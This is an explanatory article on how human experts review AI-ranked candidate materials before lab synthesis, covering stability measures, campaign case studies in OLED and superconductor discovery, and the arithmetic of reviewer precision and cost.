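# Human expert review of AI-ranked candidates before experiments in materials discovery

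## What expert review before the experiment is, and what it decides

Materials discovery is the search for new solids and molecules that do something useful, such as carrying lithium ions through a battery or insulating the wiring in a chip. For most of its history, a chemist thought of a compound, made it and measured it. Software now does much of the work of proposing compounds, but making them has not sped up to match, as *Synthesizing like a chemist* (2026) points out. According to Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, the number of proposed inorganic crystals is more than ten times the number that anyone has made. A laboratory that can make a few dozen compounds a month cannot work through a list of millions, so somebody has to choose which ones to make.

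A candidate is an untested material that a model has proposed as a composition, a crystal structure or a molecule. Expert review is the step in which people accept, reject, defer or change a candidate before anyone makes and measures it. Reviewers usually see only the top of the model's ranking, called the shortlist.

### One candidate, from proposal to test

Suppose a team wants a solid electrolyte, the layer that carries lithium ions between the electrodes of a battery with no liquid in it. The team starts with a generative model, a program that has learned from a large collection of crystals to produce new ones of the same general kind. *MatterGen* (Zeni, Pinsler and Zügner, 2023) describes a well-known example from Microsoft, also called MatterGen. This diffusion model starts from a random arrangement of atoms and removes the randomness in small steps until a plausible crystal remains.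 The team specifies the elements, the property and roughly the stability it wants, and the model produces a list of structures, each giving the shape of the repeating unit and the position of every atom in it. One of them is an oxide of lithium and two other metals. Other teams screen an existing database instead, which leaves the reviewer with much the same job.

The next step is property prediction, which uses the structure to estimate a property, here how easily lithium moves. The estimate often comes from a surrogate model, a fast machine-learned model used in place of a slower calculation or an experiment. One common family, machine-learned interatomic potentials, predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom, with a tiny fraction of the computation needed for the quantum-mechanical calculation it approximates. These potentials are trained mostly on crystals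 near their resting state, and Recatala-Gomez, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Generative design of inorganic materials*, warn that they may perform poorly on highly disordered ones.

The slower calculation is density functional theory (DFT). Tracking every electron in a crystal separately is infeasible, so DFT calculates the total energy from the density of electrons at each point in space. Given a crystal structure, it produces this energy along with properties such as the band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can conduct.

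An energy on its own means little. For stability, what matters is whether the same atoms would have less energy arranged some other way, and the usual measure of this is the energy above the hull. The software considers every mixture of known phases with the candidate's overall composition, finds the mixture with the lowest energy, and subtracts:

energy above the hull = E(candidate) − min Σ xᵢEᵢ

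Here Eᵢ is the energy per atom of competing phase i, and xᵢ is the fraction of the atoms in that phase. Suppose the lithium oxide has a calculated energy of −6.97 electronvolts (eV) per atom and the lowest-energy mixture of simpler oxides has −7.00. The candidate is then 0.03 eV, or 30 meV, per atom above the hull, and in principle it would release a little energy by decomposing into that mixture. A candidate with lower energy than every competing mixture becomes part of the hull, so its energy above the hull is zero and theory predicts that it is stable.

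A candidate 30 meV per atom above the hull may still be worth trying. *Generative models for crystalline materials* (Metni, Ruple and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly all observed bulk inorganic solids lie within about 100 meV per atom of the hull, though the tolerable gap varies with the chemistry. Sometimes a less stable form is the useful one. In *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026), a team used MatterGen to generate hafnium-zirconium oxides, targeting about 100 meV above the hull, because the form with the desired electrical behaviour typically lies some 50 meV above the ordinary one. A low value also doesn't guarantee that a structure can be made. The Materials Project, a public database of computed crystals, lists 21 structures of silica within 10 meV of the hull, and Prein and colleagues point out that cristobalite, a very common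 form of silica, is not among them. Standard DFT describes a crystal at absolute zero, not at furnace temperatures.

Ranking reduces all these numbers to one order, which loses some information. A weighted score can place an excellent conductor that is barely stable beside a mediocre one that is easy to make. In their proposal for a discovery platform, *AIMBio-Mat*, Mei, Acharya and colleagues (2026) argue that people may reasonably choose different weights, so the platform should keep the trade-offs visible.

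The reviewers then receive the shortlist, along with the structures, scores and any other evidence the team has collected, and give a verdict on each candidate. Suppose they accept the lithium oxide. Someone then follows a recipe to make it, weighing the starting powders, grinding them together and heating them. The resulting powder may or may not be the intended material.

Laboratories usually use powder X-ray diffraction to check whether a synthesis produced the predicted structure. They shine X-rays on the ground-up product. Regularly spaced layers of atoms reflect the beam strongly only at particular angles, which depend on the spacing, so each crystal structure gives its own series of peaks. An analyst compares the measured peaks with those calculated from the predicted structure and estimates which phases the powder contains, and how much of each. Success can be a matter of degree.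 Among the compounds that Prein and colleagues report making, Nd₃BTeO₉ was almost pure, while the target form of Y₂MnFeO₆ made up 3.3% of its sample.

Researchers only then measure how well lithium moves through the powder, the property they were looking for. A powder with a perfect diffraction match can still conduct lithium poorly.

In a closed loop, the results, including failures, go back to the model that chooses the next round. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* that this choice usually has two parts. A surrogate model estimates the outcome of each possible experiment and how uncertain that estimate is. A rule called an acquisition function then uses those estimates to pick the next experiment, typically balancing a likely good result against the chance to learn something.

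Prein and colleagues started with 4.4 million computed structures. A model scored each for synthesizability (whether current methods can make the material), and the team kept only the highest-scoring ones. Simple rules then removed compounds containing platinum-group metals, non-oxides, and toxic compounds, which left about 500 candidates. The team removed some of these after a language model with web search found signs that somebody had already made them. An expert removed more, leaving 80. The team tried to make 24. Eight samples stuck to their crucibles, and seven of the 16 tested by diffraction matched the target. The experimental work took three days.

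### Four verdicts, and the questions behind them

In the design by Mei and colleagues, experts "approve, revise, or reject" what the system suggests, and they can also ask for more evidence first. That makes four possible verdicts:

- Accept: the laboratory makes the candidate as proposed.
- Reject: the laboratory does not make it. A rejection on grounds that no high score can outweigh, such as a serious hazard, is a veto.
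- Defer: the reviewer wants something else first, perhaps a better calculation, a literature search or a price, and the candidate waits.
- Change: the reviewer alters the candidate, for instance by swapping a scarce metal for a cheaper neighbour. The old scores then no longer apply. If the lithium oxide loses one of its metals, the 30 meV figure goes with it.

Working systems may give reviewers only a few answers to choose from. *Toward Human-AI Co-creation to Accelerate Material Discovery* (Zubarev, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2022) describes an IBM tool for judging molecules in which reviewers answer "no", "uncertain" or "yes" to whether a candidate merits further exploration.

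A one-word verdict combines several largely unrelated judgements. The most basic is whether the candidate is chemically plausible. The expert in Prein's team rejected BaTe₂O because it would need unrealistic oxidation states (roughly, the charges that atoms carry in a compound) in a furnace supplied with oxygen. Another judgement is whether the candidate is new. The same expert rejected DyO₂ because chemists have probably already explored such a common formula.

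Reviewers also judge whether the lab can make the material with the equipment it has. Chemistry has no unified theory of synthesis, and Metni and colleagues note that specialists often decide this from experience and rules of thumb. Reviewers consider whether the ingredients, fumes and finished product are safe, and whether the lab has the money, furnace time and weeks of skilled labor the work requires.

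Scores are least useful for the last question, whether the answer would be worth knowing. For example, the essay *Expert-supervised-AI Cycle from Hypothesis to Real-World Materials Discovery* describes a search for lithium conductors that turned up three promising families, all containing lithium, silicon and sulfur, with chlorine, bromine or iodine as the fourth element. Their computed energies looked similarly good, so stability alone gave little reason to prefer iodine. The researchers chose it to test the idea that negative ions of clearly different sizes help lithium move, and the choice led to a new fast conductor, Li₇Si₂S₇I.

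It helps to record separately whether a candidate is new and whether it is plausible, because a reviewer would mark both a known material and an implausible one as "reject". A material that someone has already made needs no experiment, but it may be good evidence that the model proposes sensible candidates. An implausible candidate is evidence that the model does not.

### Who judges, and when

The lithium oxide went through case-by-case review, meaning a person looked at that candidate and gave a verdict. Chemists also reviewed individual candidates in an early search for OLED molecules, the light emitters in many phone screens. This method is slow, but it lets reviewers draw on knowledge that nobody has written down.

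Expert knowledge can also be written down as rules for software to apply. In *Embedding human knowledge in material screening pipeline as filters*, Das, Ji and colleagues (2024) began with more than 100,000 formulas, each combining an alkali metal, a heavier metal such as lead or bismuth, and a halogen. Two rules, that the charges must cancel and that the element that attracts electrons most strongly must carry the most negative charge, left about 50,200. Removing formulas in which one element appears in two oxidation states left 8,645, and removing rare oxidation states left 1,410. Two last filters, which compared the proportions of the elements with those in known related compounds, left 27. The researchers stopped there and did not try to make any of them.

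Some of these rules are hard, meaning that a stable compound is very unlikely to break them. The requirement that charges cancel is one. Others are soft. The rule against mixed oxidation states, for example, would also reject Pb₃O₄, which exists. Das and colleagues acknowledge this but keep the rule because such compounds are difficult to make and would take up laboratory time. *Chemical filters for ultra-high-throughput materials screening and generation* (2026) makes the strictness adjustable from permissive to conservative, but someone still has to choose the setting.

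People can also step further back and approve only the goal and the limits. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent use an instrument that separates and identifies chemicals to search for the best oxidant for making a dye. (The dye was a known molecule, so this is chemistry rather than the discovery of a new solid.) An expert approved the objective, the method, the budget of injections and the list of samples once, at the start. After that, the agent chose what to measure next without asking. Its longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted nearly eight and a half hours, during which it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. The researcher could stop it at any moment, and the software refused an injection that the agent requested before the researcher had switched execution on. The limits were less firm than intended,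 because the interface had no way to amend an approved campaign. When the researcher raised the cap from 20 injections to 30, the change went straight into the record without going through the approval step.

How much people can reasonably leave to an automated laboratory depends on how serious a failure would be. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) classes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for inorganic powders, as fully autonomous, and calls that much autonomy an unacceptable risk at national facilities that many groups share.

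Projects can combine these arrangements, as Prein's team did when it had an expert review candidates that automatic rules had already screened. But the arrangements fail in different ways. A reviewer's mistake usually affects one candidate, while a faulty filter repeats the same error on every candidate it screens. People who approve only the limits never see the candidates, so they can prevent only the problems they anticipated.

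### Why the review counts as oversight

Expert review comes between computation, where a bad candidate costs almost nothing, and the laboratory, where it costs real money and can hurt someone. According to Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, a test of seven language models from mid-2026, a laboratory run takes hours and often costs hundreds of dollars. The models found over 500 new materials that looked good in calculations, and the company also asked for a recipe for each. A language-model grader, using criteria written by thin-film specialists, sorted the recipes into those a reviewer would attempt, those unlikely to succeed and those a reviewer would not attempt. It put only one in the first group, and some of the others were dangerous to try. A laboratory that tried them all would have spent about $100,000, nearly all of it on failures.

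Expert review matters most as the last easy opportunity to reject a candidate, because a laboratory can recover from waste but cannot undo an exposure to a toxic gas. Mei and colleagues require human approval before experiments even in their lowest tier of risk, where the system only ranks candidates for the laboratory. That approval has to be more than a formality. *Safe-SDL* (2026), on safety in automated laboratories, contrasts meaningful oversight with "perfunctory approval of opaque AI decisions" and calls for safety information that people can absorb in the time they have.

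Checking results after an experiment differs from reviewing candidates beforehand because the checker has a measurement to examine, while the reviewer had only a prediction. In the dye study, three organic chemists examined the agent's identification of the product, and the team then made a pure reference sample to confirm it. Later checks also catch problems that reviewers let through. Prein and colleagues found only after synthesis that three of their nine successful products (seven targets and two related forms) were nearly identical to compounds that the Materials Project already listed as made.

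A check on results also covers only the candidates that somebody made. It can reveal a false acceptance, where reviewers pass a candidate that then fails, but not a false rejection, where they turn away one that would have worked. About 420 of the 500 candidates that passed Prein's automatic rules did not make the final list of 80. The team made none of those 420, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

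## How discovery campaigns have run the review

The clearest account of expert review comes from a 2016 search for OLED molecules, in which chemists voted on candidates through a website. Later campaigns worked with far longer lists, but reports on several of them give much less detail about how people chose from those lists.

### A vote on molecules

An OLED produces light by passing a current through an organic molecule. In conventional emitters, only one in four of the excited states the current creates can give off light. The rest are called triplets. Many displays recover the triplets' energy with a heavy metal, usually iridium, which is scarce and expensive. Gómez-Bombarelli, Aguilera-Iparraguirre and colleagues (2016), in *Design of efficient molecular organic light-emitting diodes by a high-throughput virtual screening*, looked for molecules that recover this energy without a heavy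 metal. If the energy gap between the triplet and the light-emitting state is small enough, the device's ordinary warmth lifts triplets across it, and the molecule emits delayed light.

The team's software built each molecule by joining a fragment that donates electrons to one that accepts them, sometimes with a bridge in between. From 110 donors, 105 acceptors and seven bridges, it made more than 1.6 million molecules, using a blacklist to exclude unstable patterns. Simulating all of them would have taken too long, so the team used a neural network trained on the finished simulations to choose which to simulate next. They simulated over 400,000, of which about 900 looked extremely promising.

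The human review ran monthly. According to *Towards a better screen*, an article from Harvard's engineering school, the two lead researchers picked the most promising molecules and made a "baseball card" for each one, a profile with its key figures. Collaborators at Samsung and MIT then voted on the molecules with a tool the team nicknamed "molecular Tinder". Each batch held around 100 molecules that shared some structural features. About 2,500 molecules reached the vote in all, according to both the article and the paper.

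Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues had two to six synthetic chemists rate each batch of molecules. They asked the chemists to consider each molecule's predicted properties, its novelty and how easily a chemist could make it, and to vote yes, unsure or no. An example ballot shows a drawing of each molecule with a nickname, its weight, the energy of the light it absorbs and the predicted gap. *Turbocharged molecular discovery of OLED emitters*, a conference paper from the same project by Gómez-Bombarelli, Aguilera-Iparraguirre and colleagues, gives the number of raters as two to ten, includes device engineers among them, and lists stability as a criterion instead of novelty.

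Of the numbers on the ballot, the gap probably mattered most. The team estimated the rate of delayed emission with a formula that, for a given colour, comes down to

rate ∝ f / (1 + 3 exp(ΔE / kT))

Here f is the strength of emission from the light-emitting state, ΔE is the gap, and kT is the thermal energy, about 0.026 eV at room temperature. The two molecules on the example ballot have predicted gaps of 0.180 and 0.104 eV. If they were otherwise alike, the second would emit its delayed light nearly twenty times as fast. But the predicted gaps were off by 0.1 eV on average, more than the difference between the two molecules. The ballot shows the gap to three decimal places with no margin of error, so a voter could easily have trusted it too much.

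After the vote, some of the collaborators met in person to go through each batch. They used the votes to decide where to spend their time, often on the most popular molecules or on those the voters disagreed on. The group then agreed on a small set to send to the laboratory. The whole process, including the discussion, took each person about four hours per batch of 100 molecules, or less than two and a half minutes per molecule.

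The reviewers' comments also influenced which candidates they saw in later months. In response, the theorists added new fragments to the generator or banned weak bonds and unwanted groupings of atoms. Less often, they changed the simulations. Sometimes the discussion led chemists to look for a new route to a molecule that the group liked but didn't know how to make.

The team reported devices containing four of the molecules. Such devices are usually rated by external quantum efficiency, the number of photons that come out for every hundred electrons that go in. The four devices reached 22.0%, 20.6%, 12.7% and 11.9%. The team wanted molecules that covered a range of behaviour and would test its predictions, so the two lower figures don't necessarily mean the voters made mistakes. The best molecule and the third-best differ mainly in the position of one atom in a ring. The colour is a little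 disappointing because the search focused especially on blue, and the devices shone most strongly at 501 to 524 nanometres, which is blue-green to green.

It is also unclear how many molecules the team made. The number was probably more than four, because the team checked its simulations against 17 of its own measurements on compounds from the same search. Without a full list of the molecules that passed the vote and what happened to each, nobody can calculate how often the voters were right.

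### Experts who edited the list

The next campaign looked for superconductors, materials that carry current with no resistance below a critical temperature. Its experts did more than accept or reject the model's candidates. In *Closed-loop machine learning for discovery of novel superconductors*, Pogue, New and colleagues (2022) trained a model on the formulas of known superconductors, without using crystal structure, and applied it to compounds in the Materials Project and the OQMD, a similar database. Software removed candidates nearly identical to materials in the training data, since a formula such as Mg₃₃B₆₇ is nearly the same as that of the known superconductor MgB₂.

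In one round, this left 190 predictions for the experts, who had information that the model had not used, including calculated stability. Only 39 of the 190 were stable, and 83 were within 50 meV per atom of the hull. The experts gave priority to stable compounds and to compounds that somebody had already reported making, because a prediction can be tested only if the laboratory obtains the right compound. If that compound then doesn't superconduct, the prediction was wrong.

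The experts also corrected for a weakness in the model. Cuprates, a family of copper oxides, have some of the highest critical temperatures known, but many are insulators until chemists dope them by changing their composition slightly to add or remove electrons. Models trained on cuprates tend to give high scores to insulators that could never superconduct. The experts therefore preferred metals and materials that are easy to dope. They also considered how easy and safe each material would be to make, and ruled out any whose synthesis needed extremely high pressure.

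For some predicted metals, the team instead looked at related compounds with the same structure and promising electronic properties. Pogue and colleagues give the example of ZrNi₂In, which led them to their main find, a superconducting signal at about 9 kelvin (K) in mixtures of zirconium, indium and nickel. Alloys of this type usually have critical temperatures well below 5 K, so the team thinks nobody would have searched there for a higher one without the model. The model's builder, New, told Johns Hopkins APL (2023), the laboratory that ran the project, that the discovery came from the screening procedure "combined with domain expert insight".

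Over four rounds, the team tested fewer than 100 compounds. It used X-ray diffraction to check that it had made the intended material, and a magnetic measurement to look for superconductivity. Besides the new signal, it counted five rediscoveries of known superconductors missing from the training data.

That count uses a loose standard. The model worked from formulas alone, so the team counted a prediction as correct if a small change in composition would produce a superconductor. Hafnium nitride chloride (HfNCl), for example, superconducts when lithium is inserted between its layers. For CsFe₂Se₃, the evidence comes from related compounds, all under very high pressure.

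The new signal is real, but its source is uncertain. *Closed-loop Superconducting Materials Discovery* (Pogue, New and colleagues, 2023) reports, in the supplement to the published version, that the samples with the strongest signals contained several phases. Some had gold-coloured flecks, which pointed to zirconium nitride, which superconducts just below 10 K. However, samples the team made that were known to contain the nitride superconducted only below 6 K, which counts against that explanation. Nearly pure ZrNi₂In gave only a weak signal. Another group had also reported a 9 K transition in ZrNi₂In in a 2004 conference abstract, although some of its members had found no sign of one five years earlier.

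Pogue and colleagues say their method more than doubled the success rate of superconductor discovery. They compare it with an earlier search in which several teams of experts made over 1,000 compounds and succeeded with about 3%. Their own rate was a little over 6%, from six successes in fewer than 100 compounds. But five of the six were already known, and their experts had deliberately favoured compounds with a published history. The rate for the new superconductor alone is slightly more than 1%. The earlier search also used different materials and methods, so even a fair count would not separate the experts' contribution from the model's.

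### Two compounds out of ten million

The choice is much harder to follow in *Structural constraint integration in a generative model for the discovery of quantum materials* (Okabe, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Their method, SCIGEN, makes a diffusion model place some of the atoms in a chosen geometric pattern, such as the kagome lattice, a flat network of triangles and hexagons. Physicists are interested in these patterns because they can produce unusual magnetism.

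SCIGEN generated 10.06 million structures. Four automatic checks, including charge balance and predicted stability, left 1.01 million. The team ran DFT on 26,000 of those, and just over half reached an energy minimum within the allowed number of steps. A classifier labelled 41% of the structures with completed calculations as magnetic.

The team then made two compounds, TiPdBi and TiPdSb. In one sentence of the main article, Okabe and colleagues explain that they chose these because titanium matters both for this kind of magnetism and for useful devices, and because nobody had reported either compound. They don't say who made the choice, what the shortlist looked like or which other titanium compounds they considered. Oddly, neither compound contains any of the ten magnetic elements that the main search placed at the corners of its patterns.

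Neither candidate came out as predicted. The predicted formulas have equal numbers of each atom. The bismuth compound the team obtained was TiPd₀.₂₂Bi₀.₈₈, with less than a quarter of the expected palladium, and the antimony compound was Ti₀.₅Pd₁.₅Sb, with three times as much palladium as titanium. Their crystal symmetries also differed from the predictions. The team thinks that atoms sharing sites at random and more stable competing phases probably caused the differences, and it presents the experiments as leads for further work, not as confirmation of the model. Strictly speaking, both candidates were false acceptances, although the laboratory made two new materials.

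A stated reason is more useful when an experiment can prove it wrong. The researchers who found the lithium conductor Li₇Si₂S₇I chose iodine because of an idea about ion sizes, and if the compound had conducted badly, that would have been evidence against the idea. An interest in titanium is a good reason to make a titanium compound, but the result can't show whether that interest was the right way to choose one.

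### Who chose ElementsClaw's superconductors

ElementsClaw is a more automated system, in which a language model plans the work and calls other models trained on atomic structures. Li, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery*, report that it screened 2.4 million crystals, found 68,000 likely superconductors and guided the team to four new ones. Only one of the four came from the 68,000. The team had already found the other three by a different route.

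The earlier search started with about 72,000 structures from two existing collections, and the team kept the 1,524 with a predicted critical temperature above 4 K. A language model read the literature on each, and people checked every compound it marked as a known superconductor. The set contained 158 known superconductors, 385 compounds known not to superconduct, and 981 whose status was unresolved. The team trained a classifier on the first two groups and used it to score the third.

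Li and colleagues publish a dialogue from this stage, which makes it possible to see who decided what. The user asked the agent to plot the results, and it reported that zirconium was common among the promising candidates. The user then asked which element gave the highest average score when paired with zirconium. The answer was rhenium, but the average came from only two compounds. Next, the user dictated a series of filters:

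| Instruction from the user | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Keep those the classifier scored as superconductors | 314 |
| Remove materials whose superconductivity is already settled | 273 |
| Remove anything in the training set | 246 |
| Remove radioactive and toxic elements | 166 |
| Remove entries whose formulas do not match | 146 |
| Remove high-temperature and high-pressure phases | 139 |
| Remove structures that are hard to make or purely theoretical | 139 |
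| Remove unstable or unconfirmed phases | 53 |
| Keep only those containing zirconium or rhenium | 14 |

The filter for difficult syntheses removed none of the 14 candidates. The agent then ranked them by the classifier's confidence, as the user had asked, and recommended Hf₂₁Re₂₅, Zr₂VRe₃ and Zr₂₁Re₂₅.

The team gives conflicting accounts of what came next. In the supplement, the researchers write that they "ultimately selected" all three for synthesis. In the main text, they say they chose Hf₂₁Re₂₅ over Zr₂₁Re₂₅, which is known to be difficult to make, and their list of samples does not include Zr₂₁Re₂₅. If the main text is right, a person rejected one of the agent's top three for the kind of reason the synthesis filter was supposed to cover.

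People set the rules the agent used to rank Hf₂₁Re₂₅, the first of the four new superconductors, and then made the final decision on it. People and the agent divided the work differently for the other three.

HfZrRe₄ came closest to being chosen by the agent, although the interest in hafnium, zirconium and rhenium had come out of the earlier dialogue. The agent generated structures across a grid of compositions of these three elements, then filtered them by stability, predicted critical temperature and the classifier's score. The workflow yielded three compositions, including HfZrRe₄, and the team made all of them.

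Zr₄VRe₇ was already in GNoME, a large collection of predicted crystals. ElementsClaw predicted that a different arrangement of the compound's atoms would be more stable than the one listed there, and diffraction confirmed the new arrangement.

Zr₃ScRe₈ is the one that came from the 68,000. Because its first experiments had already succeeded, the team told the agent to look for compounds that kept the same crystal framework and left the rhenium atoms in place. The search found several. The team used the score only after this narrowing, choosing Zr₃ScRe₈ because it had the highest predicted critical temperature among the compounds made of zirconium, scandium and rhenium.

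The laboratory made eight compositions, and six were superconductors (the four headline compounds and two close relatives of HfZrRe₄). Their critical temperatures were between about 2.5 and 6.5 K. The model had predicted 6.9 K for Hf₂₁Re₂₅, but the measured value was about 2.5 K.

Zr₂VRe₃ was the clear false acceptance. Its predicted critical temperature, 11 K, was the highest of the agent's three recommendations. The team made it but found only a faint superconducting signal, which probably came from an impurity. Li and colleagues blame the magnetism of the vanadium atoms, which can break up the electron pairs that superconductivity depends on. The model's training data did not capture this effect, and a physicist reviewing the list might well have raised it. But a reviewer who rejected every candidate containing vanadium would also have rejected Zr₄VRe₇, which does superconduct.

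### What the campaigns leave unknown

The table sets the campaigns side by side.

| Campaign | Before the human choice | How people chose | Made and tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLED emitters, Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues | 1.6 million built, over 400,000 simulated, about 2,500 put to a vote | Chemists and device engineers voted, then met | Four reported in devices | Efficiencies of 12% to 22% |
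| Lithium conductor | Three families with similar energies | Researchers tested an idea about ion sizes | Iodine family pursued | Li₇Si₂S₇I, a fast conductor |
| Superconductors, Pogue and colleagues | 190 predictions in one of four rounds | Experts weighed stability, past reports, electronic type, ease and safety | Fewer than 100 compounds | Five rediscoveries, one new signal near 9 K |
| Quantum materials, Okabe and colleagues | 10.06 million generated, 1.01 million passed checks, 26,000 sent for DFT | Interest in titanium; little else described | Two compounds | Two new materials, neither as predicted |
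| ElementsClaw, Li and colleagues | 72,000 structures cut to 14; separately, 2.4 million cut to 68,000 | Researchers set the filters and picked from ranked results | Eight compositions | Six superconductors |

The SCIGEN work documents the human choice least. Pogue's team explains its criteria well but doesn't state in the main text who applied them or how many candidates each one removed. The OLED papers describe the voting but don't include the tallies. ElementsClaw's dialogue is the most detailed record of the five, but it leaves unclear what happened to Zr₂₁Re₂₅.

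Even with better records, a team can't tell what the review added unless it knows what would have happened without it. Suppose reviewers pick ten candidates from a shortlist of 100 and four of them work. The review added no successes if four of the model's top ten would also have worked, but it added three if only one would have.

None of the four papers reports a comparison of that kind. The 3% figure in the superconductor study comes from people working without the model, so it doesn't show how the model would have performed on its own. The reviewers' effect is even harder to isolate in the OLED project, because they changed the generator as well as choosing from its output. Those changes may have improved later batches, and a comparison of accepted and rejected molecules would miss that improvement.

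The ElementsClaw study came closest to testing whether a rejection was correct. The team deliberately made HfZrRe, which the system had excluded as unstable, and it separated into a mixture of phases, as the calculation had suggested. But this was only one candidate, and the software, not a human reviewer, had rejected it.

A larger test of the chemists' votes could have adapted the method the OLED team used to choose molecules for simulation. The team followed the neural network's ranking nine times out of ten and picked the tenth molecule at random, so that the search would keep covering the whole library. In the laboratory, it could similarly have made a few molecules that the chemists had voted against. That would have cost far more than a simulation, but it would have given some idea of how many good molecules the chemists were rejecting.

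## How accurate a review must be to help

None of those campaigns measured how often its reviewers were right, but the arithmetic used for diagnostic tests can still give the accuracy they need. A screening test for a rare disease can be right about most patients and still give mostly false alarms, because healthy people greatly outnumber sick ones. Similarly, when few candidates are good, reviewers can judge most of them correctly and still approve mostly bad ones.

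### From accuracy to precision

Let b be the base rate, the share of candidates reaching review that would succeed if the laboratory tested them all. Let s be the share of good candidates that reviewers accept, and f the share of bad ones that they accept. Out of N candidates, Nb are good, and reviewers accept Nbs of those. The other N(1 − b) are bad, and reviewers accept N(1 − b)f of them. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that succeed, so N cancels:

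precision = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

Dividing precision by b gives the gain over testing at random.

In an invented example, reviewers assess 1,000 candidates, 50 of them good. They accept 70% of the good candidates (s = 0.7) and 20% of the bad ones (f = 0.2), which gives 35 good and 190 bad. Precision rises from 5% to 15.6%, a factor of 3.1, but 15 good candidates are lost and 84% of the accepted candidates still fail. The overall share of correct verdicts is a poor measure of a reviewer, because these reviewers judge 795 candidates correctly, while someone who rejected everything would judge 950 correctly and discover nothing.

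*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016), a mathematical model of drug research, expresses the same relation in terms of odds. Each stage of selection multiplies the odds of success by s/f. Here that ratio is 3.5, which turns odds of 50 to 950 into 35 to 190. If s and f are equal, the review leaves the odds unchanged. Halving f to 0.1 would raise precision to 27%, while accepting every good candidate and keeping f at 0.2 would raise it only to 21%.

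If the team requires acceptances from two reviewers whose mistakes are independent, the share of good candidates accepted becomes 0.7² = 0.49 and the share of bad ones becomes 0.2² = 0.04. On average, 24.5 good and 38 bad candidates get through. Precision is about 39%, but the team loses about half of the good candidates.

One accurate reviewer may be preferable to several less accurate ones. Scannell and Bosley rate any basis for a decision, including an expert's "gut feelings", by its predictive validity, which is the correlation between the scores it gives and the eventual outcomes. In one simulation, a tenth of the candidates were good and each step passed the top tenth on its own score. One step with a correlation of 0.9 required screening 14 candidates for each good one found. Two steps at 0.7 required 33, and three at 0.6 required 70. When there were several steps, their scores were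 also correlated with one another to the same degree. In a later article, *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, Scannell, Bosley and colleagues add that a careless or biased committee can do much worse than its information allows.

Researchers already evaluate prediction models for materials by their gain over random testing, which Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2023) call the discovery acceleration factor in *Matbench Discovery*. About 15% of the crystals in their test were stable, so even a perfect model could do only 6.5 times better than chance. The best model in their December 2024 results accepted 86% of the stable crystals and 5% of the unstable ones, so 77% of the crystals it accepted were stable, a fivefold gain over chance. A good candidate in this test is a crystal that is stable according to DFT, which is easier to check than whether a laboratory can make the material.

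### A full laboratory and an open budget

The harm from rejecting a candidate that would have succeeded depends on whether the laboratory would have had room to test it. *Optimal Decision Making in High-Throughput Virtual Screening Pipelines* (Woo, Qian and colleagues, 2021) sets the thresholds for a series of computer screens separately for two cases, one with a fixed budget, where the aim is to find as many good candidates as possible, and one with an open budget, where the aim is to balance the number found against cost. The same two cases can be used for expert review.

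Suppose the laboratory can make only 225 samples. A random selection would include about 11 successes, while the reviewers' selection includes 35. The reviewers' rejection of 15 good candidates matters little here, because random selection would have missed about 39.

The fairer comparison, though, is with the model's 225 top-ranked candidates. In drug discovery, *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* reports that molecules with better computed scores succeeded more often in the laboratory. If 10% of the model's top 225 would succeed, they include 22 or 23 successes, and the review adds about 12 rather than 24.

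A second reviewer adds no successes here. The laboratory would first make the roughly 62 candidates that both reviewers accepted, then fill the remaining places from those that only one accepted. On average that gives 24.5 + 10.5 successes, the same 35 as with one reviewer. If the laboratory has room for only 62 samples, however, the second reviewer raises the expected number of successes from about 10 to 24.

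Now suppose the laboratory could test all 1,000 candidates. Each test costs 1,000 units and each review costs 50. A second reviewer sees only the candidates the first accepted.

| Policy | Total cost | Successes found |
|---|---|---|
| Test everything | 1,000,000 | 50 |
| Test what one reviewer accepts | 275,000 | 35 |
| Test what two reviewers accept | 123,750 | 24.5 |

One review saves 725,000 units and loses 15 successes. It therefore pays only if a lost success costs less than 725,000 / 15, or about 48,000 units. In general, with T for the cost of a test, R for the cost of a review and A for the share of candidates accepted:

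limit per lost success = ((1 − A)T − R) / (b(1 − s))

The second review saves another 151,250 units but loses 10.5 more successes, so it is worthwhile only if a success is worth less than about 14,400 units. If a success is worth more than 48,000 units, the cost of 48 tests, the laboratory should skip the review and test everything. A material with a real chance of going into a commercial battery could easily be worth that much, though one more entry in a database of known compounds is less likely to be.

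### As models improve and tests get cheaper

Better models should send reviewers a higher share of good candidates. If the reviewers' own accuracy stays the same, they then have less to add:

| Base rate | Precision after review | Gain over random | Limit per lost success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4% | 3.4 | 248,000 |
| 5% | 15.6% | 3.1 | 48,000 |
| 20% | 46.7% | 2.3 | 10,800 |
| 50% | 77.8% | 1.6 | 3,300 |

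Measured base rates in materials work vary even more widely than this. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 compounds that large databases listed as stable or nearly so. Eight formed, either in the predicted structure or in another ordered arrangement of the same atoms, a base rate of 24%. Only three of the eight had compositions nobody had reported before, so the rate is 9% if success requires novelty. Of two earlier searches they cite for contrast, one kept to a single, well-understood chemical family and made 15 of 16 targets, while the other, among sulfides and selenides, made none of 15. The illustrative reviewers would have hindered the first search more than they helped, raising precision from 94% to 98% while rejecting four or five of the 15 good candidates. They could not have improved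 the second, because none of its targets was made.

The 34 compounds also show how far simple software checks might raise the base rate. Di Gianluca and colleagues looked for compounds with a low predicted chance of disorder (different elements randomly sharing the same kind of site), an energy below the hull in one database, and a structure that springs back when its atoms move slightly. Eleven compounds met all three conditions, and eight of those formed, while none of the other 23 did. In the terms used above, s is 8/8, f is 3/26 and precision is 73%.

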